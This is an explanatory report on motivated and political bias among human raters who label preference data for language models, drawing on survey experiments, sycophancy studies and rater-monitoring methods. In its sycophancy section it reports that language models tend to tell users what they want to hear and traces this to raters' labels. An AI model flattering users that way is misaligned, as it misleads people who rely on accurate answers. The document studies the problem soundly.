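The appeal removed about two-thirds of the bias, as much as the money did. This is the best evidence that something like an importance instruction can reduce directional bias, but the reduction of 6.6 points has a standard error of 3.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. Besides stressing importance, the message also told people that the questions had right answers and that they would see a score.

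The appeal hardly changed the share of correct answers. Respondents made fewer errors that favoured their party and more that did not. Prior and colleagues suggest that some of them overcorrected, giving an answer unfavourable to their party when they could have given the correct one. Raters could do the same. An opponent of nuclear power who is trying hard to be fair might stop voting for bad responses that criticise it, but also start voting against good ones. The labels would then no longer favour one side, but they would contain no fewer mistakes.

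For half of the 2008 respondents, the researchers mentioned President Bush in the questions. This seemed to make answers somewhat more partisan, and it roughly halved the effect of the appeal and the payment. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a reminder of party loyalty strengthens the directional goal. Raters often cannot avoid such reminders, because users write the prompts and may well name a politician.

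The appeal and the payment reduced bias among people who knew more about politics, but made no difference among those who knew little. People who knew little may have wanted to answer correctly but had nothing better than a partisan guess. Without an appeal or payment, the most knowledgeable respondents were the most biased, as Taber and Lodge also found. Political knowledge seems to help people both to defend a welcome answer and to find the right one. A knowledgeable person who wants to be accurate can report the unemployment rate, but has no such figure to report when judging the strength of an argument for gun control.

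In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues also paid people for correct answers. They ran one experiment within a large 2008 election survey and another in 2012 with workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. According to Prior and colleagues, payment reduced the gap between Republicans and Democrats by slightly more than half. In the 2012 experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Apparently, some people had been giving a partisan answer even though they knew they didn't know the right one.

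Raters usually have to choose one response even when they cannot tell which is more accurate, and they may then choose the one whose conclusion they like. Letting them skip the comparison or mark it too close to call might therefore remove some directional bias by itself.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments that paid Americans (3,364 in total) for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly by making people more likely to believe true headlines that suited the other party (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). An intervention that encouraged accuracy without money also worked.

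If raters responded in the same way, their willingness to vote for a correct response they dislike would increase more than the appeal of a false response they like would decrease. The benefit would depend on how strong the bias was at the start. Cutting the tilt in the coal example by 30% would raise the share of raters who choose the correct response from 40% to 51%, and cutting it by two-thirds would raise that share to 65%. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments did not measure bias in log-odds.

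To pay for correct answers, a requester must know which answers are correct, and a requester who knows that may not need the rater. People who expect payment may also report what they think the answer key contains instead of what they believe. For example, someone who distrusts official unemployment figures can still give them as answers to earn $2. An appeal for accuracy needs no answer key and costs almost nothing, which is why Prior and colleagues recommend it to survey researchers.

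### Believing an answer or only giving it

A message asking for accurate answers doesn't include the unemployment rate, so if partisans answer differently a few seconds after reading one, many of them must have known that their usual answer was doubtful, or could have worked it out. Prior and colleagues use the term motivated responding for giving the usual answer anyway. They distinguish it from motivated information processing, in which people dismiss or play down unwelcome information when they encounter it. Someone who processes information this way may not have a more accurate belief to report.

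Motivated responding can take different forms. Some partisans know the right answer but give another to cheer for their party or to try to influence public opinion. Others don't know the answer and reason, for example, that the economy must be bad because the other party is in power. They could make a better guess with a little more effort.

The survey experiments suggest that a reminder to be accurate can help even when people knowingly give wrong answers, at least if they are only cheering for their side. They lose little by being honest, and the reminder makes clear that the question is not an invitation to show support. A rater may likewise vote for a response because they agree with it, without having asked themselves which one is more accurate. Telling this rater that the task is to judge accuracy could change the label without changing any belief. The survey results provide little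 evidence about raters who lie to influence the finished system.

Sincere bias is harder to remove. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes an experiment with political claims unfamiliar to most people. The researchers summarised 20 academic findings in tweet-length messages and changed half of them to contradict the original result. They then asked 350 American workers on Mechanical Turk to share the messages they believed and discard the others. All participants received $1.50, and half could also earn $0.10 for each message they classified correctly. Partisan belief persisted even when participants were paid for accuracy.

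The unfamiliar material probably explains why payment reduced bias less here than in the surveys. Participants had no relevant facts to recall, so those with strong political views could sincerely find the claims they welcomed more plausible. The bonus was also small, at most $2 for all 20 messages, but Prior and colleagues removed about as much bias with a message that offered no money as with $2 per answer.

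Preference labels probably involve both kinds of bias. When a response contradicts something the rater knows well, an instruction to be honest may persuade the rater to say so. But such an instruction helps less when the rater is reading a claim for the first time, as happens with many responses. The rater then needs a way to check which claims are true, or a method such as considering the opposite.

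### When distrust looks like bias

Some of the disagreement that remains after an appeal for accuracy may not come from a wish at all. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence for directional bias about climate change would look the same if people wanted only the truth but trusted different sources. They use Bayesian updating, a rule for combining an existing belief with new information according to how certain each one is. In a simple version of the rule:

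new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × reported value

w = s₀² / (s₀² + s₁²)

Here s₀ is a person's uncertainty about their old belief and s₁ is their uncertainty about the report. Suppose two people think that human activity accounts for 20% of recent warming, give or take 20 points. Both read a scientific report that puts the figure at 100%. One trusts the report to within 20 points, so w is 0.5 and their estimate rises to 60%. The other distrusts climate scientists and allows for an error of 60 points, so w is only 0.1 and their estimate rises to 28%, even though both may be trying equally hard to be right.

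Under directional bias, a person's trust in the report depends on whether they like its conclusion. Druckman and McGrath stress that researchers can rarely detect this from people's final beliefs. Experiments avoid the problem if they randomly assign a wish, as in the quiz with a future partner or opponent, or if an appeal changes people's answers without giving them new information about the subject. Such an appeal would presumably not change answers based on honest distrust.

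If a rater rejects Response A because they distrust the health agency it cites, telling them that their choice is important will not make them trust the agency more. They may even feel obliged to vote against the response more firmly. A requester would have a better chance of changing the rater's mind with evidence from a source the rater already trusts.

### Answering to one's own side

Accountability can strengthen a directional goal if the audience shares that goal. In a 1984 experiment on bargaining rather than judgement, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt studied negotiators representing other people. When negotiators did not expect to work with the other party again, being accountable to their own side made them more combative and led to deals that were worse for the two sides combined. When they expected to cooperate in future, accountability improved the deals.

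Rathje and colleagues found that paying people to identify headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate at telling true news from false. Nobody had asked them to believe those headlines, so thinking about what their allies would like was apparently enough to make their own judgements worse. Tetlock's participants similarly moved towards the views of a liberal or conservative they expected to face.

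Telling raters that someone will review their choices could therefore reduce directional bias or increase it, depending on whom they imagine as the reviewer. A rater who opposes nuclear power and imagines a colleague with the same view may expect more trouble for choosing the correct response than for choosing the false one.

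## Which biases in preference labels are directional?

The best-documented bias in preference labels is a lean towards responses that agree with the user. It isn't clearly directional, because the rater may not care whether the user is right. A lean towards the rater's own opinion is much more likely to be directional, but most measurements of it come from related work such as fact-checking. The preferences for long, confident and neatly formatted answers mostly come from mental shortcuts.

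### Agreeing with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters working for Anthropic chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature scored +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature carried in raters' choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference d built from the features:

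d = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Here φ is a feature's score and α is its weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back from the analysis, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A six-point rise from 50% is 0.24 in log-odds, far less than the tilt of 1.5 that gave the false answer about coal its majority. But the analysis gives each feature the same weight in every comparison, so it could hide a larger effect on the questions people care about most.

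It also treats all agreement alike, although a good response should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid. They examined three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models' responses; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four responses. A language model classified each claim and scored how much each response agreed with it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In two checks, the model's output matched human judgments on about 92% and 93% of examples.

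The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which labelers preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
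| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters also favoured agreement when the user had the facts right, so part of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found is harmless. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that were wrong.

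Neither analysis used data on the raters' own beliefs, so neither can show that raters wanted the user's conclusion to be true. A rater may choose the agreeable response because it seems kinder, or because people are usually satisfied when they get the answer they hoped for. Such a rater would have favored the opposite conclusion if the user had stated it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a stronger preference for agreement when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, which looks more like tact than a desire for the user to be right. An accuracy instruction might still help by reminding these raters to judge responses on accuracy rather than tact.

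Raters who don't know the facts can produce the same labels. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed raters two responses to each, one that convincingly endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. Five raters judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when an AI model had rated the misconception as plausible. The researchers had used a preference model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each false response, so the errors were unusually persuasive. Telling these raters that their choice was important would not have given them a way to check the facts.

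### Agreeing with oneself

Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might prefer a response that endorses a user's false belief. The rater may find the response more supportive of the user without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and favour the response that matches it. Only the second reason, which they call self-agreement, can be directional, although it may also come from an honest mistake that the rater has no wish to defend.

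A simple calculation shows how to tell agreement with the user from self-agreement. Let u be the tilt towards the user's view and s the tilt towards the rater's own, and suppose that they add up. A rater who shares the user's view then leans towards it by u + s, while a rater who holds the opposite view leans towards it by u − s. If a share p of raters hold the user's view, then:

average tilt towards the user's view = u + (2p − 1)s

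Suppose u is 0.25, s is 1, and the user in the coal example says nuclear power is deadlier. Raters who agree with the user choose the correct response 46% of the time, and those who disagree choose it 86% of the time. If raters are evenly split, self-agreement cancels out of the average tilt and only u remains.

The bias cannot cancel out when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because the labeller then always shares the user's mistake and p is 1. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than hiring independent raters does, but they did not test this. Going by the calculation, independent raters should help only if they don't share the user's mistake. If nearly everybody believes a myth about diet, p is close to 1 no matter who labels the responses.

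The three datasets offer a rough test. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and on invalid moral claims they favoured agreement far more than the raters in the other datasets did. That fits the conjecture, because a person who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has a stake in the answer. Over all claims, however, the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. Its raters had instructions to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, which may have weakened the contrast. The comparison is also inconclusive because the datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

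Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared claims with low and high stakes for the user. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Taken at face value, Chatbot Arena voters, who asked their own questions, became more biased when more depended on the answer, as Kunda suspected people would, while HH-RLHF's paid raters became less biased. But the study did not assign stakes at random, and people ask different kinds of questions when the stakes are high. The result therefore does little more than give a reason to test importance instructions separately on these two groups.

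### Raters' opinions and politics

Measuring self-agreement requires knowing raters' own opinions. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) presents a design that collects them. Raters read two statements on each side of ten disputed topics, such as abortion and capital punishment. Following guidelines with examples, they mark the wording of each statement as biased or neutral, or answer that they don't know. Afterwards they give their own opinion on each topic on a five-point scale.

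The researchers predicted that raters would be more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. For example, a rater who wants abortion to be illegal might see a statement that calls it murder as neutral. The 2018 paper contained no results, but the same researchers confirmed the prediction in an experiment published in 2019. *Investigating and Mitigating Biases in Crowdsourced Data* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) cites that experiment as evidence that strong opinions bias labels even among experienced raters.

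This comes close to demonstrating directional bias. The guidelines supply a standard, and having statements on both sides of each topic helps separate a political lean from a general tendency to call things biased. That tendency varies with politics. Hube and colleagues describe earlier work by Yano, Resnik and Smith in which conservative raters perceived more bias than others did in both very liberal and very conservative statements. A requester who looked only at the liberal statements would have mistaken this for partisanship.

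Professional fact-checks offer a firmer standard for measuring bias. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues) reanalysed 200 American raters' judgements of 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. On a scale from −1 for false to 1 for true, raters overestimated the truth of statements by 0.32 on average. Republicans and very conservative raters overestimated it most. Raters showed only a slight trend towards favouring statements that suited their own politics, and it was clearest among Republicans.

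Raters believed too much of what they read, so this slight trend towards doubting other parties' statements made them more accurate. On average, they judged those statements more accurately than their own party's. An instruction that made them trust both equally, by doubting other parties less, would have removed the directional bias but added mistakes. Draws and colleagues treated these results as exploratory and ran a new study, which again found that raters overestimated truthfulness. It also suggested that overconfidence and liking the speaker could affect their judgements.

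In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, followed by headlines that suited their own side and then those that suited the other. They seem to discount partisan headlines in general, and the other side's more heavily. Only the difference in ratings between the two sides' headlines could reflect a directional goal, and some of that difference may be honest distrust of the sources.

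Politics also affects how people rate AI responses. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that conservatives rated responses as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. It also reports that Black participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive than White participants did. But a preference label records a comparison. If a conservative rater adds the same amount to the scores of both responses, the difference d does not change and the same response wins. These figures show that groups use rating scales differently, but not that they would choose different responses.

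Labels that describe a text are harder to interpret. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters classified social media posts about American elections. Their ideology was associated with whether they called a post speculation (Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1) and, less strongly, with whether they called it hate speech (0.17). Conservatives tended to apply the speculation label less and the hate speech label more. They may have been protecting their own side or may have understood the two terms differently.

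Differences between political groups' labels can carry over to models trained on them. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that when rating user reactions to LGBTQ+ news, Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. Models trained separately on each group's labels showed the same pattern, although they agreed with one another more than the raters had.

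Political lean is strongest when people choose between whole AI systems. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes experiments with one chatbot designed to lean left and another to lean right. In these experiments, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If the remaining conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, liberals were 0.95 further towards it than moderates in log-odds, and conservatives were 1.7 further away. A tilt of 1.5 is therefore not absurd. But the tilt is probably smaller when people judge an answer under written guidelines, which is a different task from choosing a source to consult.

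Raters with different politics can also share standards of quality. Users of the social network X write and rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated notes written by language models higher than notes written by people. The advantage was largest among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning ones. When one text is plainly better, a moderate directional bias may not change which one raters prefer. Directional bias should distort labels most when two responses are nearly equal in quality but reach different conclusions.

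### Length, confidence and formatting

Raters who prefer long, confident or tidy answers usually have no stake in the conclusion. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for labels in HH-RLHF that reflected a preference for length, or for agreement and flattery. Their method estimates how much each training label harms a reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons. People checked 100 of the flagged labels and judged 47 to be wrong. Because the method selects suspicious labels, the error rate in the whole dataset could be much lower. Knowing that a label is wrong also doesn't tell us why the rater chose it.

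Shortcuts can serve a directional goal too. Kunda argues that people tend to pick the rule of judgement that leads to the answer they want. An opponent of nuclear power might find a long response thorough when it criticises nuclear power but padded when it defends it. In an average over raters with different opinions, this bias would look like a weak preference for length, or none. To detect it, a requester would have to check whether length helps a response more when the rater agrees with its conclusion. An instruction to read carefully might remove the ordinary length bias without affecting this selective one.

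### Can a preference be inaccurate?

All this assumes that a lean in the labels is a fault. One could object that a preference label records a preference, which is neither true nor false. If liberals and conservatives prefer different answers about abortion, the difference is information about what they value, and an instruction that removed it would make the labels worse. Some researchers in natural language processing, known as perspectivists, want training data to keep such disagreements. *Whose truth is it anyway* draws on their work to question whether even the classification of political positions has a single ground truth.

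The objection is strongest when the requester wants the rater's own values. Community Alignment was created to study how values differ, so a rater who chooses the response closest to their convictions has done what the researchers asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this in their analysis by putting religious and value-based claims, and reports of personal experience that nobody else can verify, into separate categories instead of labeling them valid or invalid.

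An accuracy goal gives raters little to correct in such comparisons. They can still misreport a preference through haste, or hold one that depends on a false belief, such as preferring a diet plan because they wrongly think it is safe. A warning to choose correctly could also lead raters to guess the requester's values and conform to them. A requester who worries about a political lean in purely evaluative labels would do better to change who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise suggest more representative groups of raters.

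The objection fails for factual comparisons, such as the one about coal. A label that rewards the false answer is misleading even if the rater sincerely prefers it. An accuracy goal is also well defined for these comparisons because there is a correct answer, even if the rater doesn't know enough to identify it.

Comparisons based on guidelines also have a target, but the person requesting the labels sets it. Hube and colleagues insist that raters should apply the rules they receive, not their own opinions. An opponent of abortion can still judge whether a response describes both positions fairly. But the target is only as clear as the rule, and some rules make agreement with the user look correct. The raters for HH-RLHF had to choose as the user who wrote the request would. If that user clearly wanted reassurance, a conscientious rater might choose the flattering response, and an accountability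 instruction could make that choice more likely.

Many comparisons mix these kinds. A response about the minimum wage may misstate the evidence on employment and then recommend a policy the rater supports. A single vote combines the rater's judgement of the evidence with their opinion of the policy. A requester could instead ask two questions, which response is more accurate and which one the rater prefers, and attach the accuracy instruction only to the first.

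## How does a rater's task differ from a laboratory judgement?

Preference rating meets only some of the conditions under which accountability reduced bias in the laboratory. A rater may hear once that somebody will review the work and then make hundreds of choices. Raters can learn much of what the reviewer wants from the written guidelines, and most checks cover only the choice, not the reasoning behind it. Raters also know they are already under review, so another notice probably changes less for them than for a student who would otherwise answer anonymously. But raters can often look up facts, and they may lose income if a reviewer finds their work poor.

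Public evidence about these working conditions is patchy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, notes that OpenAI described in 2022 how it hired and screened raters but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Nvidia has published much more, including the full guidelines for its HelpSteer3 preference data, which it released in March 2025.

### One notice, many judgements

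Tetlock's participants learned of the coming interview shortly before they gave a few opinions. A requester who gives notice at the start of a project can match that timing for a rater's first comparison, but the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

Raters' workloads differ between projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine responses to rank, or more than 800 prompts per contractor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's vendors engaged more than 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3, and three to five of them judged each of 40,476 comparisons. That is only about 20 to 30 comparisons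 per rater, excluding the ones Nvidia discarded. Some raters can do much more than the average, though. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, five contractors supplied about half of the data.

Raters may also overlook the notice, as some of the regulators in the mock trial did. Nvidia's guidelines contain pages of flags, scales and tie-breaking rules, and a rater could easily miss a sentence about review among them.

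The order of steps within each comparison can also encourage bolstering. Nvidia's raters score each response on five scales, including correctness and clarity, and rank the pair. The instructions then ask them to write 50 to 250 words on why each response deserves its helpfulness score, and 10 to 50 words on why they prefer one of the two. Each explanation has to open with the verdict. Asking for reasons before scores would be closer to the arrangement that worked for Tetlock's participants.

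### Guidelines as a known audience

Laboratory participants thought most carefully when they did not know what their audience believed, but raters often know a good deal about theirs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Their guidelines included a political example, in which a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail and a good response should reject the premise.

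A rater who wants to please such a reader may adopt the reader's view. This isn't always harmful. Nvidia tells raters to generally prefer a response that points out a false premise, so a rater who follows this rule will vote against a response that flatters a mistaken user. But this works only if the requester foresaw the problem and judged it correctly.

Requesters can also tell raters to prioritize the wrong thing. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for its final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers really cared about. A rater who expected to defend a training label would therefore have had to defend it by a standard that ranked helpfulness above truthfulness.

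Whether conformity is a fault depends on what the requester wants from raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for, in which case conformity is the whole job. They can supply independent evidence, about facts or about what a community thinks, which conformity spoils. Or they can have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

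Coyne reports that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers, unlike OpenAI's, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter raters by agreement. These raters knew less about their audience, so their situation was closer to the laboratory condition that encouraged careful thought. But they could discuss hard cases in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks made them less independent.

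Many guidelines leave raters unsure whose standard applies. An instruction to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could refer to company policy, community standards or the rater's own view. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report, cites an analysis in which 77% of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a neglected edge case. Vague guidelines hide the requester's views, but they may also leave an accountable rater guessing at those views instead of examining the evidence.

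### Answering for the choice or for the reasons

Process accountability requires somebody to look at how the rater reached a judgement, which is impossible with only a preference label. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater may prefer the response that accurately lists possible illnesses, another the response that sends the user to a doctor, and a third the one that calms the user down. Each follows a reasonable principle, but the label doesn't show which one. Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also weigh conflicting principles. Judges' decisions slowly build up as precedents that others can review and correct, but preference labels have no comparable system of review.

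In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia researchers used a language model to classify what raters mentioned in their written explanations of their choices. Only 5.9% of explanations discussed style, such as politeness, and 1.4% discussed factors related to sycophancy. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had made raters concentrate on substance.

The figures could equally mean that raters had learned which reasons were acceptable. An opponent of nuclear power who preferred Response B because it agreed with them would probably write that Response A was incomplete, and may believe it. A reviewer would have to compare the rater's explanations across many items to see whether the rater objected to incompleteness only in responses they disliked.

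The explanations are also brief. Their average length fell from 483 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference to 215 in HelpSteer3, after Nvidia limited them to one or two sentences. Writing one is much less demanding than a taped interview with a stranger who may ask anything.

### Will anybody really check?

Tetlock's accountable participants had no reason to doubt that they would be interviewed, but a rater who has made 1,000 choices knows that nobody will ask about every one. Whether the threat of review is credible depends on how requesters monitor raters, which they do in three main ways.

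People who collect labels can compare a rater's choices with those of an expert or researcher. For WebGPT, OpenAI's researchers completed about 100 comparisons and had all raters do the same ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a cheaper version run by the project's vendor, Scale AI. A few trusted raters judged many items, and the vendor mixed the ones they agreed on into other raters' work as hidden tests. The tests were indistinguishable from the real items at first, but the real items began to look different as training changed the model's writing. An observant rater could then have recognised the tests and been careful only on those.

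Requesters can also compare raters with each other. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia used about 1,000 American raters and removed labels from those who consistently disagreed with the rest. It collected up to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed most. Nvidia reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly.

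| Source and date | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Two raters choosing the best of four texts, on two tasks | 38% and 46% |
| *WebGPT*, December 2021 | A rater and a researcher | 74% |
| | Two raters | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Two raters who had passed the screening | 72.6% |
| | Two raters hired without screening | 77.3% |
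| *HelpSteer2*, June 2024 | Helpfulness scores before filtering | kappa 0.465 |
| | Helpfulness scores after filtering | kappa 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | Preferences after filtering | kappa 0.890 |

OpenAI's raters agreed with researchers about as often as with each other, and the screened raters agreed no more than the unscreened ones. A reviewer who disagrees with a rater therefore has little reason to conclude that the rater was careless. Nvidia later reported much higher agreement, partly because it had already thrown out the labels that disagreed.

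The third way is to give raters some items twice and see whether their answers match. Liu and colleagues recommend this method, which they call self-consistency monitoring, because expert inspection requires so many items. They calculated how many items an expert would need to check to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes chooses at random. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert needed 100 to 500. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses the rater weekly, the expert has to redo such a large share of the work that, as Liu and colleagues point out, the company might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

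A small calculation with their formulas shows why. Let η be the share of items on which a rater pays attention. The chance that two labels match is then

P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how much each item reveals about attention. When an expert checks the rater, c is small if the responses are close in quality, since attentive people would often disagree anyway. Suppose that 60% of attentive raters, and likewise of experts, would pick A. Then c is 0.04, and the chance of a match is 52% for a rater who always pays attention and 51.6% for one who does so 80% of the time. No feasible inspection could detect that difference. With repeated items, c depends only on how steady the rater's own opinions are. Liu and colleagues use 0.98 in their simulations, which gives matches of 99% and 89%. Over 50 repeated items, the careful rater would contradict themselves at most once or so, and the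 other rater about five times.

### Paying for good results

Liu and colleagues also ask how a company should pay raters whose effort it can't see. In what they call a binary contract, raters receive a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if they pass a test, such as answering enough repeated items consistently. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of items passed. They compare both with an ideal case in which the company observes the quality of the work directly.

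The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under the linear one, where n is the number of checked items. Raising n from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size under the bonus contract and to 25% under the linear one. The bonus does worse because it motivates people mainly when they are near the pass mark. A rater comfortably above it gains almost nothing by trying harder, while linear pay rewards every improvement.

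Liu and colleagues derived these results mathematically for raters who dislike risk and choose their effort to suit the contract, but did not test the contracts on people. If the results hold in practice, basing part of raters' pay on how many of their checked answers pass should work better than a single bonus for good work. But both contracts reward attention, and directional bias is a different problem. An opponent of nuclear power who votes for Response B today will probably do so again next week, and so earn the full reward for consistency.

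### Why agreement can protect a shared bias

Comparing raters with each other reveals a bias that only a few have but misses one that most share. In the coal example, the tilt of 1.5 led 60% of raters to choose the false response. A rater who chooses the true response therefore agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time, while one who chooses the false response agrees 60% of the time. If the requester pays for agreement or removes raters who often disagree, accurate raters will earn less or be more likely to be removed.

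Filtering labels by agreement increases the bias. Suppose five such raters choose between A and B, and the requester keeps the three labels that agree most. The false response wins 68% of the time, up from 60% for a single rater. The kept labels always agree, although two of the original raters would have agreed only 52% of the time. If the requester instead uses three raters and discards every comparison on which they split, 77% of the remaining labels favour the false response. Nvidia's procedure is more complicated because it uses a graded scale, but keeping the labels that agree has the same weakness.

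Expert checks help only if the experts do not share the bias. OpenAI's screening favoured people whose judgements matched its researchers', including on which texts were sensitive. Coyne regards testing raters against designers' labels as a sign that the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. He thinks measuring agreement suits factual questions but not tasks where raters should represent a varied public, because disagreement is then part of what the requester wants to know.

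An accountability instruction could strengthen this effect. Raters who are told "We will compare your choices with those of other raters" have a reason to choose what they expect the majority to choose, even if they privately think most people are wrong about nuclear power, for example. Draws, Rieger and colleagues list this kind of risk under self-interest in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021), warning that raters may make more incorrect decisions because other people might examine those decisions. They also reviewed three years of papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference and found that such biases could have affected most of the studies but that researchers rarely looked for them. A requester could reduce the risk by comparing raters' choices with verified facts, using a set of test items on which the true answer pleases each political side equally often.

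### Could strain bias many raters in the same way?

Working conditions might create a shared bias among raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the strain of spending months on distressing material under heavy workloads may lead raters to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and validate feelings without reservation. Because many raters work for the same vendors on the same schedules, their preferences might shift together.

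This bias would be harder to remove than random error. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and makes each of those labels 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting response. This raises the overall share favouring that response from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not correct it. Agreement checks would not reveal the bias either, because the affected raters would agree with one another.

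Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for validating responses will grow with exposure to distressing content, but they have no data to support this. Their numbers are invented for illustration, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people view violent or abusive material. Only companies with records on individual raters could test the prediction. It is also unclear whether the bias would be directional, because a strained rater may want comfort without caring which conclusion is true.

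If the hypothesis is right, accuracy instructions could backfire, because telling exhausted raters that a wrong choice may harm someone would add to the pressure on them. Shorter shifts might improve the labels more than such instructions would.

### Facts, time and money

An accuracy goal helps only people who have a better way of judging, and raters have a clear advantage over most laboratory participants in this respect. Nvidia's raters may search the web to check claims, although they may not use AI tools. They have ranked criteria to apply, and those who judge scientific or programming answers need a relevant degree or work experience. On the coal question, a rater who wants to be right can look up deaths per unit of electricity, whereas the students in Nairobi could not look up how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease.

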